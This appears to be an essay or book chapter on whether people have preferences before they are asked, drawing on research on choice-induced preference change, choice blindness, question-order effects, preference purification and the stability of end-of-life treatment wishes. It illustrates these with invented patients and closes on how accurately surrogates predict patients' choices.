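Suppose a woman's true liking is 6 out of 10 for a toaster and 5 for a coffee maker. Ratings are imprecise, and she first rates both 5.5. Because the ratings are equal, the experimenter offers her a choice between the two, and she probably takes the toaster because she likes it more. When she rates the products again, she has no reason to make the same errors, so on average her ratings come out near 6 and 5. The chosen product has risen by half a point and the rejected one has fallen by half a point, which makes a spread of one point, although her liking for both has not changed.

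She might also take the coffee maker by mistake. The chosen product's rating then falls and the rejected one's rises, for a spread of minus one. If she takes the toaster 80% of the time, the average spread is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. It would be zero if she chose at random. Rating errors would normally cancel out over many people and products. Here they don't, because the experimenter uses the woman's own choice to sort the products into "chosen" and "rejected", and that choice is evidence of which one she already liked more.

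The same reasoning explains why easy choices produce little spreading, a result psychologists had counted as support for dissonance theory. A woman who rates one product 8 and another 3, and then takes the first, has told the experimenter almost nothing new. When Izuma and Murayama simulated 10,000 experiments on people with fixed preferences, hard choices produced clear spreading and easy choices hardly any, as dissonance theory predicts.

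Chen and Risen found a version of the problem in an experiment on children by Egan, Santos and Bloom. Each child rated three stickers equally, then chose between two of them, A and B. A child who took A then chose between B and the third sticker, C. Children took B only 37% of the time, and the experimenters compared this with the 50% they expected if rejecting B had not made it less appealing. But a child who picks A over B probably prefers the stickers in one of three orders: A, B, C; A, C, B; or C, A, B. B comes ahead of C only in the first. If the three orders are equally likely, children whose preferences never change will take B a third of the time.

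### Experiments that remove the artefact

To measure how much spreading comes from this artefact, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank fifteen art prints twice. Each student also chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth, half of them before the second ranking and half after it. The two prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places among students who chose before the second ranking, and by 1.75 places among those who chose after it. Choosing cannot have caused the movement in the second group, and the difference between the groups could easily have arisen by chance.

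Chen and Risen then ran a second experiment designed to produce more dissonance. In their first, students made a dozen choices and took home only one print, so they may have had little to rationalize. In the second, 100 students made the critical choice knowing that they would get the print they picked. Rankings spread by 1.94 places among those who chose between the two rankings and by 0.94 among those who chose afterwards, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is incorrect as stated, although it can be repaired in a particular case. The error does not affect the experiments, in which rankings spread even among people who had not yet chosen anything.

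Another way to remove the artefact is to have people make choices that reveal nothing about what they already like. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) asked people to rate holiday destinations and then to choose between pairs of them that supposedly flashed on a screen too fast to see. The screen showed only strings of nonsense letters for two thousandths of a second, so nobody could have been following a preference. The researchers then told people which destinations they had supposedly chosen. People raised their ratings of these destinations, but not of destinations that a computer had picked for them.

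Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that properly controlled for the artefact and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. An earlier meta-analysis of conventional studies had found an effect of 0.61. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, later combined 43 artefact-free studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of 0.40, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.49. They found no evidence that publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, explains it. The one-place difference in Chen and Risen's second experiment is about 0.38 standard deviations, so an effect of 0.40 means that choosing between two prints typically moves them about one place further apart in a ranking of fifteen.

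Some experiments have found no effect of choice on preferences. *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* reports no change in 44 people who made blind choices between landscapes, though an effect this small is easy to miss with so few people. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) provides stronger evidence. It reports a large, preregistered experiment with real incentives that found no support for an effect of choice on preferences among risky options. Choosing may influence a person's taste in gambles less than her taste in pictures. Nobody knows which of the two a decision about a ventilator resembles more. It involves risk, as gambles do, but its outcomes are less familiar than money.

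### Defending a choice one did not make

Choice blindness is failing to notice that you have received something other than what you chose. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) showed 40 people, mostly students, fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Participants chose by pointing at one of the cards, which lay face down, and for some pairs the experimenter slid the card over and asked them to explain their choice. In three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants detected only a third of these swaps, even counting those who said at the end that something had seemed odd. The rest of the time, they explained why they preferred a face they had turned down a few seconds earlier.

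The participants then went through all the pairs again, this time without any swaps. If they had received the face they chose, they chose it again 93% of the time. After a swap, they stuck with their original choice only 57% of the time, and only 44% of the time when they had not noticed the swap. Finally, they rated each face separately, out of ten. They rated the faces they had chosen and received 1.2 points higher than the ones they had rejected. After a swap the gap was 0.2 points, mostly because they had come to like the rejected face more.

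Chen and Risen's objection does not apply here, because the experimenter decided which face the participant ended up with. If anything, noise would make this result less likely, because the original choice is evidence that the person liked the face the experimenter took away.

The extra time spent looking at the rejected face might explain the change, since people tend to like things more as they become familiar. Johansson and colleagues tested this on another 40 people. Half went through the card trick and then chose again, picking the same face as before in 83% of the ordinary pairs and 62% of the swapped ones. The other half held one of the two faces for ten seconds, without being misled about which they had chosen. They chose consistently 88% of the time after holding the face they preferred, and 78% of the time after holding the other. Familiarity may therefore explain some of the effect.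 The difference between 62% and 78% only just reached statistical significance, and the test treated every pair as independent although each person contributed several, so the result is less certain than it looks.

People might also notice the swap and be too polite to mention it. Johansson and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants' pupils widened, as they do with surprise, when the participants reported a swap but not when they seemed to have missed it. Johansson and colleagues also take this result as a reason to prefer self-perception to dissonance as an explanation, because the participants showed no sign of discomfort.

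It is more plausible that many people have moderately stable preferences, which a false belief about their own past choice can override, than that these people had no preferences about the faces. Having no preferences is hard to reconcile with the 93%, since people without a preference would not choose so consistently when left alone. If choice blindness proved that people have no preferences, it would also prove that they have none about many other things. The same group of researchers has found it with jam and tea in a supermarket, with voting intentions a week before a national election, and with moral opinions, where about half of the participants noticed that their answers had been reversed.

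If so, noise can cause real change. In the toaster example, the woman took the coffee maker by mistake one time in five. If she infers from this that she prefers coffee makers, the mistake becomes a preference. Johansson and colleagues conclude that measuring any preference might change it. This may partly explain why hardly any of Halpern's seriously ill patients revised their advance directives when they learned that the default had influenced them. By then, they may have regarded the ticked box as their own decision.

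### Asking what someone intends to do

Asking a person what she expects to do, even without asking her to choose, can affect what she does later. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect. In an early study, Steven Sherman (1980) asked people by telephone whether they thought they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. Nearly half predicted that they would. When a caller made the real request a few days later, about 31% agreed, compared with about 4% of people who had not received the first call. People greatly overestimated how often they would have agreed without the first call, but making the prediction brought their behaviour much closer to it.

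Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein (1993), in *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior*, studied purchases in a national sample of more than 40,000 people. People asked in a survey whether they intended to buy a car were over 35% more likely to buy one in the next six months, though this is a relative increase and few people buy a car in any six-month period. Asking repeatedly made people with little intention of buying less likely to buy. Both effects were weaker among people who had already owned the product, which fits the view that people construct preferences mainly about unfamiliar things.

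The estimated effect of asking people about a behavior on whether they do it has shrunk as the studies have improved. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 published tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. A meta-analysis by Wilding and colleagues (2016) found 0.14, with smaller effects in more carefully controlled studies. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) updated a review of randomized trials after several large preregistered studies came out. It found an effect of 0.06 across roughly 100,000 people, and signs of publication bias. If half of a group would do something without being asked about it, an effect of 0.24 would raise the share to about 59%, and an effect of 0.06 to just over 52%.

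Changed behaviour is also weak evidence of a changed preference. A woman who has wanted a flu vaccination all autumn may book one simply because a survey asking whether she intends to has reminded her. Sherman's volunteers may have felt bound by what they had said, without wanting to collect money any more than anyone else did. Wood and colleagues found little support for any of the main proposed mechanisms, so it remains unclear how often a question changes what people want rather than what they remember or feel obliged to do.

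### When one question changes the answer to the next

The order of questions in a poll can change people's answers. In 1948, 36% of Americans said that their government should let communist reporters work in the United States. The share was 73% among people who were first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters. The usual explanation is that the first question reminds people of fairness, which they then use as a reason when answering the second.

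In a 1997 Gallup poll that Wang and Busemeyer (2013) analyzed, interviewers asked about a thousand Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether Al Gore was. Half heard the question about Clinton first. Leaving out people with no opinion, the answers in per cent were:

| | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 49.0 | 56.3 |
| Yes to Clinton only | 4.5 | 2.6 |
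| Yes to Gore only | 17.7 | 19.9 |
| No to both | 28.9 | 21.3 |

When people were asked about Gore first, 76% said they trusted him, compared with 67% when they were asked about Clinton first. Trust in Clinton rose from 53% to 59% when his question came after Gore's.

Zheng Wang, Jerome Busemeyer and others model such effects with the mathematics of quantum physics because, in quantum theory, measuring something changes it and the order of measurements matters. They don't claim that the brain is a quantum computer.

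The simplest version represents a person's state of mind as an arrow of length one on a sheet of paper. Each question has a yes direction and a no direction, at right angles to each other. The chance that she says yes is the squared cosine of the angle between her arrow and the yes direction. When she answers, her arrow jumps to the direction of her answer, and the next question starts from there.

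Suppose the yes directions of two questions, A and B, are 30° apart, and an arrow representing a person's state of mind is 30° from yes on B and 60° from yes on A. If someone asks her A first, her chance of saying yes is cos² 60°, or 25%. If someone asks her B first, she has a 75% chance of saying yes to it. A yes moves her arrow to within 30° of yes on A, so her chance of then saying yes to A is 75%. If she says no to B, her chance of saying yes to A is 25%. Her overall chance of saying yes to A after being asked B is therefore 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%. In this model, she had no answer to A before anyone asked, only a probability of saying yes, and asking B first changed that probability.

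The model suggests that even stating an impression should have an effect. White, Pothos and Busemeyer (2014) tested this in *Sometimes it does hurt to ask* by showing people two images, one pleasant and one unpleasant. Some people rated both, and others rated only the second. Those who rated the first image judged the second more extremely, so an unpleasant image was rated lower after someone had rated a pleasant one. White and colleagues conclude that articulating an impression helps to construct it. A simpler possibility is that a high rating for the first image becomes a reference point on the scale, and people may then give the next image a lower number without disliking it any more.

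The strongest argument for the quantum approach is a prediction that Wang and Busemeyer derived without fitting anything to data. Write P(AyBn) for the chance that a person whom someone asks A and then B says yes and then no, and so on. The quantum question equality, or QQ equality, is

P(AyBy) + P(AnBn) = P(ByAy) + P(BnAn).

The chance of giving the same answer to both questions does not depend on their order. In the example, whichever answer she gives first, the matching answer to the other question is 30° away, so the chance of a match is cos² 30°, or 75%, in both orders.

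For Clinton and Gore, the sum is 49.0 + 28.9 = 77.9 in one order and 56.3 + 21.3 = 77.6 in the other. Each part changed by more than seven points, but the changes cancelled almost exactly. Wang, Solloway and colleagues checked the equality in 70 national surveys of between 651 and 3,006 people and reported strong support for it in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (2014).

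One known exception to the equality is a poll about admitting the baseball players Pete Rose and Joe Jackson to the Hall of Fame. Wang and Busemeyer attribute this to background information that pollsters gave about each player just before his question, which they say changed people's minds in a way the model leaves out. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) objects that one could just as well count the background as part of the question, and then the equality should hold.

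### Explaining the same polls without quantum theory

The Clinton and Gore figures rule out the version with a single sheet of paper. In that version, the chance of saying yes to Gore after saying yes to Clinton must equal the chance of saying yes to Clinton after saying yes to Gore, because the angle between the two directions is the same both ways. The table gives 92% and 74%. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (2015) derives a set of equations that the simple model must satisfy, and shows that data can satisfy the QQ equality while failing them. Supporters can add dimensions, so that "yes" covers a plane instead of one direction. The QQ equality still holds, but the model then makes fewer other testable predictions.

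Memory is a further difficulty. Someone who says yes to A, then answers B, and is then asked A again will typically repeat her yes. In the arrow example she would do so only 62.5% of the time, because answering B has moved her arrow. *Quantum-like cognition and decision making in the light of quantum measurement theory* (2025) concludes that standard models cannot cover all such combinations of effects, and turns to a broader class of quantum measurements. A skeptic will say that people simply remember their first answer.

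The most damaging objection is that an ordinary mechanism also produces the equality. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026), which concerns language models used as stand-ins for survey respondents, proves that repeating an earlier answer satisfies it exactly. Suppose everyone has fixed opinions about both politicians, but some people answer the second question by repeating their first answer. Those who repeat always give matching answers, and the others match whenever their two opinions agree. The order of the questions changes neither group's share of matching answers, so the equality holds. Order still affects each politician's results, because people who repeat a no about Clinton lower Gore's figure, and people who repeat a yes about Gore raise Clinton's.

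This fits the poll well. If 48% of people trust both men, 5.5% only Clinton, 28% only Gore and 18.5% neither, and a third of them repeat their first answer when asked the second question, the share saying yes to both should be about 50% with Clinton first and 57.5% with Gore first. The poll found 49% and 56.3%. The other six figures also come within about a point and a half of the poll's, which is closer than one would expect given sampling error with some 500 people in each column. In this account, everyone has an opinion of both politicians from the start, and nobody's opinion changes. The fit does not prove that people behaved this way, but it means we cannot tell from the poll whether the second question revealed an existing opinion or created a new one.

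### How long a change would have to last

A second measurement, taken later and in a different form, would settle whether the order of poll questions changes people's opinions or only their answers. Pollsters almost never take one. They don't call back a week later, for instance, to find out whether people who were asked about Clinton first still trust Gore less. Without that follow-up, order effects show only that answers changed, and a lasting change in opinion is one of several possible explanations.

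The free-choice experiments measure preferences a second time, but usually within the same session. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes two older studies that waited longer. In one, the spreading was constant for half an hour, and in the other it had disappeared after 90 minutes. Both used designs open to Chen and Risen's objection, so even the spreading that lasted may have been an artefact. Sharot and colleagues later reported changes that lasted three years, but Izuma and Murayama doubt this. Sharot's team used a comparison condition based on choices the same people made at the end of the three years, after rating the options again, and those choices may have been noisier or less noisy than the ones from the first day. The team also did not report a significant difference between the two conditions at that point.

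The best evidence that choosing changes a preference comes from the artefact-free experiments and from choice blindness, where people's later ratings moved towards what they had chosen or believed they had chosen. The changes are real but mostly small, and in most cases nobody knows whether they last more than a few hours. A month after talking with the doctor, Ines might lean only slightly towards whatever she had said. That would make no difference to a patient with strong reasons on one side, but it could decide the next answer for someone whose reasons were as evenly balanced as hers, particularly if her family reminded her of the first one.

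## How much of a preference is there before the question?

A doctor's wording can change a patient's answer, and giving the answer can slightly change what she wants afterward. Neither fact settles how much of a preference she had before the doctor asked. Some researchers think people have no preferences until someone asks. Others think people have complete and consistent preferences that hasty questions hide, and most hold a view somewhere in between.

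### An improvising mind

The psychologist Nick Chater takes the first position in *The Mind is Flat* (2018). He argues that people have no inner store of beliefs and desires to consult, and that the brain makes up each thought on the spot, so quickly that it seems to have been there all along. He compares this to perception. A reader feels that she sees the whole page in sharp detail, although she sees only a few letters clearly at a time and the others become sharp when she looks at them. Chater thinks people find desires in themselves the same way, by producing them when they look. Beckett writes in a critical review, *The Mind is Flat by Nick Chater*, that Chater concludes from framing experiments that there is no point wondering which wording reveals what people really want, because their preferences "don't exist."

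Chater expects people to behave fairly consistently because he thinks new thoughts build on memories of earlier ones, much as judges decide new cases by looking at old ones. A man who has ordered tea every morning for thirty years will probably order it tomorrow. Ines has no such precedents for deciding about a ventilator, so on this view her answer should depend heavily on the question.

Attitudes to risk offer a test, because researchers have measured them repeatedly and in many ways. Chater, Johansson and Hall (2011), in *The Non-Existence of Risk Attitude*, challenge the assumption that a single attitude lies behind decisions about unpasteurized cheese, paragliding and technology hedge funds. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, of risk measures, combined data on 579,114 people and 358 measures:

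| What people did | Reliability | Average correlation with measures of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Said how willing they are to take risks | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Reported how often they smoke, drink, gamble and so on | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Chose between gambles or did similar tasks | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Reliability here is the share of the differences between people that does not come from random error, so about three quarters of the differences in the gambling tasks were noise. People's descriptions of their own willingness to take risks were much more reliable, nearly as reliable as their descriptions of their personalities. But the correlations between different kinds of measures were only about 0.1 or less. Noise alone cannot explain this, because if self-descriptions and gambling tasks measured the same attitude, their correlation would still be about 0.39, the square root of 0.61 × 0.25. Pedroni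 (2017) found that people also change their decision strategy between methods of measuring risk preference, which explains some of the disagreement.

Chater and colleagues seem to be right that no single attitude to risk governs everything a person does. The data fit less well with the claim that people have no preference before they are asked. Gambling tasks are brief, artificial and partly a test of arithmetic, so much of the noise in the results may come from the tasks.

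Chater also moves too quickly from what the brain stores to what a person prefers. Sugar in a dry bowl is soluble, although nothing in it is dissolving. Similarly, a man who would choose tea over coffee however he was asked prefers tea, even if his brain produces that answer anew each morning. In *The Mind Is Flat*, a review of Chater's book, Bekinschtein (2018) likes the idea that people improvise but objects to the claim that they have no desires, motives or fears. One can accept the first claim without the second. The reliability of a forecast depends on how much the improvised answer varies with the question.

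### Values that leave the answer open

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked in the title of a 1991 article on value elicitation whether there is "anything in there." He described two extremes. At one, people have ready answers, as in Slovic's "master list." At the other, they have only basic values, such as wanting to be comfortable or to spare their children trouble, and must work out what these imply each time. Fischhoff thought the truth depends on the question. People are more likely to have a ready answer if they are familiar with the subject, have lived with the consequences and talked about them, and face options with few outcomes that are easy to compare.

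Ines's decision meets almost none of these conditions. Suppose she values her independence and her time with her family. Long-term ventilation might give her more time with her family but less independence, and neither value determines how many extra months would make up for depending on a machine. She would have to decide that when her doctor asked, and she could decide differently on different days without changing her values.

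Some evidence from patients fits this picture. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks and asked them several times how important various aims were. Among those with enough answers to compare, the importance of being comfortable stayed the same for 86%, and that of other aims, such as remaining independent and staying out of hospital, for at least 80%. The importance of extending life stayed the same for only 61%. These figures somewhat overstate the contrast, because most people called comfort important each time, while opinion on extending life was divided, which left more room for change. Still, answers changed most on extending life, the aim that bears most directly on whether to ventilate a patient.

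*End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity* reviews studies in which between 12% and 42% of older patients with several chronic illnesses said they had no preference for any specific life-sustaining treatment, or had not yet formed one, because nobody had explicitly discussed the alternatives with them. Other patients may also have had no view but made one up for the interviewer.

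If an asker assumes that a patient has a settled answer, she may ask briefly and record an improvised reply as his considered wish. If she assumes that he has only basic values, she may lead him through a long discussion and talk him out of a view he already held.

### Dormant tastes and practiced ones

Itamar Simonson, a marketing researcher, thinks decision researchers have exaggerated how much people construct their preferences. As *The Synthesis of Preference* summarizes his 2008 paper, they often used methods that made large effects likely and told them little about ordinary choices. He believes people also have inherent preferences, which do not depend on context and can lie dormant until the person encounters the right object. Research Live's *Why do I like pillows?* gives the examples of liking cucumber sandwiches or facing forward on a train, and adds that some such preferences are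 unconscious. In the example that gave Simonson's paper its title, a shopper may pick a "medium" pillow because it sits between "soft" and "firm," but the labels have much less influence on how well the shopper sleeps.

Ines might likewise not have known whether she could adapt to life on a ventilator. There would still be a fact about whether she could, and it would matter to her welfare. But a forecaster could not infer her answer from it, because she could have refused a life she would have come to value.

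Bettman, Luce and Payne (2008), in *Preference construction and preference stability*, reply that the notion of "inherent" is unclear and that constructed preferences can be stable. A patient who weighs the same treatments by the same method, with the same priorities, will reach the same result each time without having stored it, just as people get the same total when they add up a bill twice. They also point out that construction can influence how people experience something as well as whether they predict they will like it, so the label may have some effect on the shopper's sleep.

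Their reply means that steady answers are weaker evidence of pre-existing preferences than they look. If Ines's doctor had asked her twice in the same words, she might have said yes both times because the words were the same. Better tests are whether an answer stays the same when the question changes, and whether people return to their old preferences after a decision has shifted them. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) found that preferences that shift while people are making a decision tend to drift back afterward, which suggests that people had some preference beforehand.

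Charles Plott, one of the two economists who had set out to discredit the research on preference reversals, went further than Simonson. In 1996 he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent preferences but do not know how to act on them in an unfamiliar task. With practice, feedback and real incentives, he argued, their choices come to reflect what they wanted all along, so their first answers are poor evidence of their preferences.

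The hypothesis explains why experience makes reversals less common, though experience has not eliminated them. But practice may also create the preference that people appear to discover. In repeated auctions, Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (2003) found that people's bids moved toward the prices they had already seen, as one would expect if the market was shaping their preferences. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, whose students priced an unpleasant noise, also ran auctions. Bids within each group drew closer together, but groups that had started from a high anchor did not end up at the same price as groups that had started from a low one, though they should have if people were discovering what the noise was worth to them.

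Even if Plott is right about markets, his account helps little with Ines's case. Nobody can practice being on a ventilator for years, or try both options and keep the better one. His hypothesis fits patients with a recurring illness much better. A man with lung disease who has been on a ventilator three times, and has had months at home between stays to think about it, has had something like the practice and feedback Plott had in mind.

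### Correcting a patient's answers

Economists usually judge policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences, which is hard to do if those preferences change with how a question is worded. Many behavioral economists respond by treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to reconstruct what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited ability to reason and perfect self-control. Both critics and defenders call this preference purification.

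Correcting preferences for mistakes works well where something outside the person shows what the mistake was. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), who criticise the approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, accept that households who pay more than they need to for identical energy have made a mistake, because nobody wants to pay more for the same thing. Coffee mugs are a harder case. In one experiment, students who already owned a mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students who could have either a mug or cash valued it at $3.12. One can call the difference irrational without knowing whether the first price was too high or the second too low.

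Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker (2001) consider a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has the patient's earlier answers to a survey about risky treatments, which contradict one another. They propose estimating how much the patient overweights losses and distorts probabilities, correcting for both, and choosing the treatment with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability.

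This invented case leaves out the correction for probabilities. A man with heart disease said he would accept at most a 10% risk of death for a treatment that would otherwise cure him. On a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health, his present state is worth 0.90 under expected utility. If he counts losses twice as heavily as gains, the corrected value *v* of his present state satisfies 0.9 × (1 − *v*) = 2 × 0.1 × *v*, which makes *v* about 0.82. He is now unconscious, and an operation would cure him with a 15% risk of death. The operation scores 0.85, which is above the corrected value of his present state and below the uncorrected one. A physician who follows the corrected figure will therefore perform an operation that the man, by his own answer, would have refused.

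Whether this respects him depends on whether his fear of losing what he has is an error or something he cares about. Infante and colleagues argue that purification settles such questions by assuming that inside every person is a rational agent with complete and consistent preferences, surrounded by a faulty psychological shell. Nobody has explained how this agent arrives at its preferences.

"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" describes a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. It compares him with the imaginary SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but the intelligence of Einstein, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts do not determine which is better for him overall, he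 makes no mistake by taking whichever is displayed more prominently, as Joe does. Perfect reasoning therefore need not remove the effect of the display.

The same could be true of Ines. Even with every fact about ventilators and unlimited time to think, she might still say yes after one conversation and no after the other. Or her doctor's talk of death might have led her to overlook the chance of recovery, and correcting the oversight would reveal something she already wanted. Infante and colleagues show that purification is not guaranteed to find a preference, but not that it never does.

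The philosopher Daniel Hausman, a more cautious defender of purification, replied to them, and in *On the Econ within* (2016) they acknowledged that he did not fully endorse the approach they were criticizing. He allows that sound reasoning may leave some options unranked. More recently, *The Econ within or the Econ above* has defended purification without an inner agent. It appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how well she reasoned her way to them. This avoids the implausible psychology, but when two of Ines's answers clash, structural rationality requires only that she give one up, and her other attitudes may not favor either.

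### Asking seriously ill patients again

Researchers have also asked people about treatment at the end of life and then asked them again later. In a 2014 review, Catherine Auriemma and colleagues found 24 studies from which they could calculate how often answers stayed the same. In 17 of these, more than 70% of answers did. The studies' methods varied too much to average the results, but seriously ill patients and people who had already planned their care tended to be the most consistent.

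Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, more than half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. Among the 15 better studies, the share of patients who changed rose by about seven percentage points with each additional round of questions.

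Much of the disagreement may come from how the two reviews counted. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable if she changed even once, so more questions meant more chances to change. Consider a patient who always leans the same way and gives her usual answer 90% of the time. If a researcher asks her twice, there is an 18% chance that her answers will differ. If he asks seven times, the most in any of the studies, the chance is 52%. That is an increase of about seven percentage points per additional question, although nothing about her has changed. Murali and colleagues also used the highest figure when a study gave several. On the other hand, some studies counted patients who dropped out as stable.

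Real changes also occur. Several of the studies linked changed answers to patients' health, mood or understanding of their prognosis, and Murali and colleagues mention research in which terminally ill patients' will to live fluctuated when measured every 12 hours. By contrast, *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013) reports that 86% of 85 older people in Granada, asked about imagined illnesses, gave the same answers 18 months later. Illness and the death of a relative were among the few things associated with a change.

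In *The stability of treatment preferences among patients with advanced cancer* (2019), Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues asked 104 patients whether they preferred care aimed at prolonging life or at comfort. The patients split almost evenly, and a month later 81% gave the same answer, compared with the roughly 50% expected if they had all been guessing. This result has several possible explanations. One is that about 62% had a firm preference and the others had none and answered at random. Another is that nobody had a firm preference, but everybody leaned one way and gave the answer they leaned toward 89% of the time. A third is that everybody had a firm preference and some had good reason to change it. This would fit the finding that patients' descriptions of their current health predicted whether their answers would hold.

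Asking a third time would not separate the first two explanations, since both predict that about 71% of patients would give three matching answers. For four matching answers, the predictions are 66% and 63%, and telling them apart would take thousands of patients. By the fourth question, many patients would also remember their earlier answers or have become attached to them.

### Ines and a lifelong Jehovah's Witness

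Judith, another invented patient, has been a Jehovah's Witness all her life. Witnesses believe that the Bible forbids blood transfusions. Judith refused one before an operation twenty years ago, has explained her refusal to her children many times, and carries a signed card saying that she does not want blood. She is now unconscious after an accident and will probably die without a transfusion. If a doctor had asked her last month whether she would accept one in this situation, the chance of her saying yes might have been 2% when the doctor spoke of survival and 1% when the doctor spoke of death.

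The wording makes so little difference because she ruled out transfusion before considering the risk. Talk of survival or death changes how a risk feels, but she does not reach her answer by weighing the outcomes. Her refusal is also familiar to her, and she has thought about its consequences for decades. Fischhoff expects people to have ready answers under those conditions. Even Chater could predict her answer from a lifetime of precedents. She may well have constructed the preference once, perhaps as a teenager listening to her parents, but it still counts as pre-existing because she held it long before any doctor asked.

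A forecaster who knew only Judith's religion could predict her answer much less reliably. Cynthia Gyamfi and Richard Berkowitz (2004) reviewed pregnant Witnesses' instructions about their care and found that roughly four in ten would accept some donated blood products and about one in ten would accept any. Judith's answer depends on her own commitment, which not all Witnesses share. That commitment doesn't settle every question, though. The Witnesses' organization lets members decide by conscience whether to accept certain products made from blood, such as albumin, a protein used to restore blood volume. If Judith has never thought about albumin, her answer could depend on the wording of the question as much as Ines's answer about ventilation does.

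This suggests a middle view, on which a person brings a range of possible answers to a question, some likelier than others, and being asked settles which one they give. For any treatment, the chance of a yes has a lowest and highest value across all the reasonable ways a doctor might ask. For Judith and blood, the range runs from 1% to 2%. For Ines and ventilation, it runs from 40% to 80%. A third patient's range might run from 65% to 95%. The wording changes his chance of saying yes, but yes is always his likeliest answer, so a forecaster can predict it without knowing which doctor would ask.

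The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose something close to this, which Infante and colleagues discuss. They first discard choices a person made when she could not properly attend to or process the information. They then credit her with preferring one option to another only where her choice does not depend on irrelevant features of the situation, and they accept whatever ambiguity remains. By this standard Judith prefers to go without blood, and Ines has no preference about ventilation. The first step would not change the result for Ines, because she could think equally clearly in both conversations.

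A person's range depends on which ways of asking count as reasonable. If threats and lies counted, almost everyone's range would be wide, perhaps even Judith's. If only one approved script counted, Ines's range would shrink to a single figure, but only because someone had chosen that script. A researcher can't measure one person's range by asking her in several ways, because her first answer may influence the others. Experiments therefore compare groups, and a forecaster has to use other signs to estimate how wide a particular patient's range is. The most useful signs are whether she has faced the decision before, whether she has committed to a choice in front of other people, and whether her reasons mostly favor one option.

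## What do the accuracy scores of preference predictors measure?

Nearly all published accuracy scores, both for preference predictors and for the relatives they would assist or replace, come from comparing a prediction with a single answer that one patient gave to one question on one day. Forecasters cannot check a prediction against the whole range of answers the patient might have given, because nobody can observe that range.

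### Marking relatives against a questionnaire

In the usual study, a researcher describes a medical condition to a competent person and asks whether she would want a certain treatment if she had it. The researcher then separately asks her surrogate to predict her answer. The accuracy score is the share of predictions that match the patients' own answers.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler pooled 16 such studies in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 scenarios and 19,526 comparisons, and the surrogates predicted the patients' preferences correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients chose were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy. Several studies found that physicians were less accurate than surrogates.

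A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives a median agreement of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. It gives slightly more reason to think that conversation helps. In a 1997 study it covers, surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss her values with a researcher predicted her answers better than those who had not.

A coin toss would match half of all yes/no answers, so surrogates' 68% accuracy looks like a modest success. But *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, an article that favors using AI for these predictions, claims that surrogates do no better than chance. Whether that is fair depends on what counts as chance. If most patients give the same answer, a stranger who always predicts it will be right more than half the time without knowing anything about the patients.

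### What a stranger would score

Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in a study also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, published enough detail to make the comparison. They interviewed 200 patients in a Michigan emergency department, none of whom had come in with a stroke, and asked what they would choose in four scenarios if they had one. They then put the same scenarios to the friend or relative each patient had designated. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the score of someone who guessed the more popular answer for all 200 patients.

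| Choice in the scenario | Surrogates | Same guess for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Clot-dissolving drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| Clot-dissolving drug or a standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% |
| Clot-dissolving drug or a trial that shifts patients toward the better treatment | 49% | 58% |

The stranger, who always guesses the popular answer, predicts the patients' choices more accurately than the surrogates in every scenario. He has the advantage of having learned the popular answer from these same patients, but only in the last scenario was the split close enough that he might otherwise have been in much doubt about it. The surrogates rated their certainty that the patient had chosen as they did between 7.5 and 8.4 out of 10.

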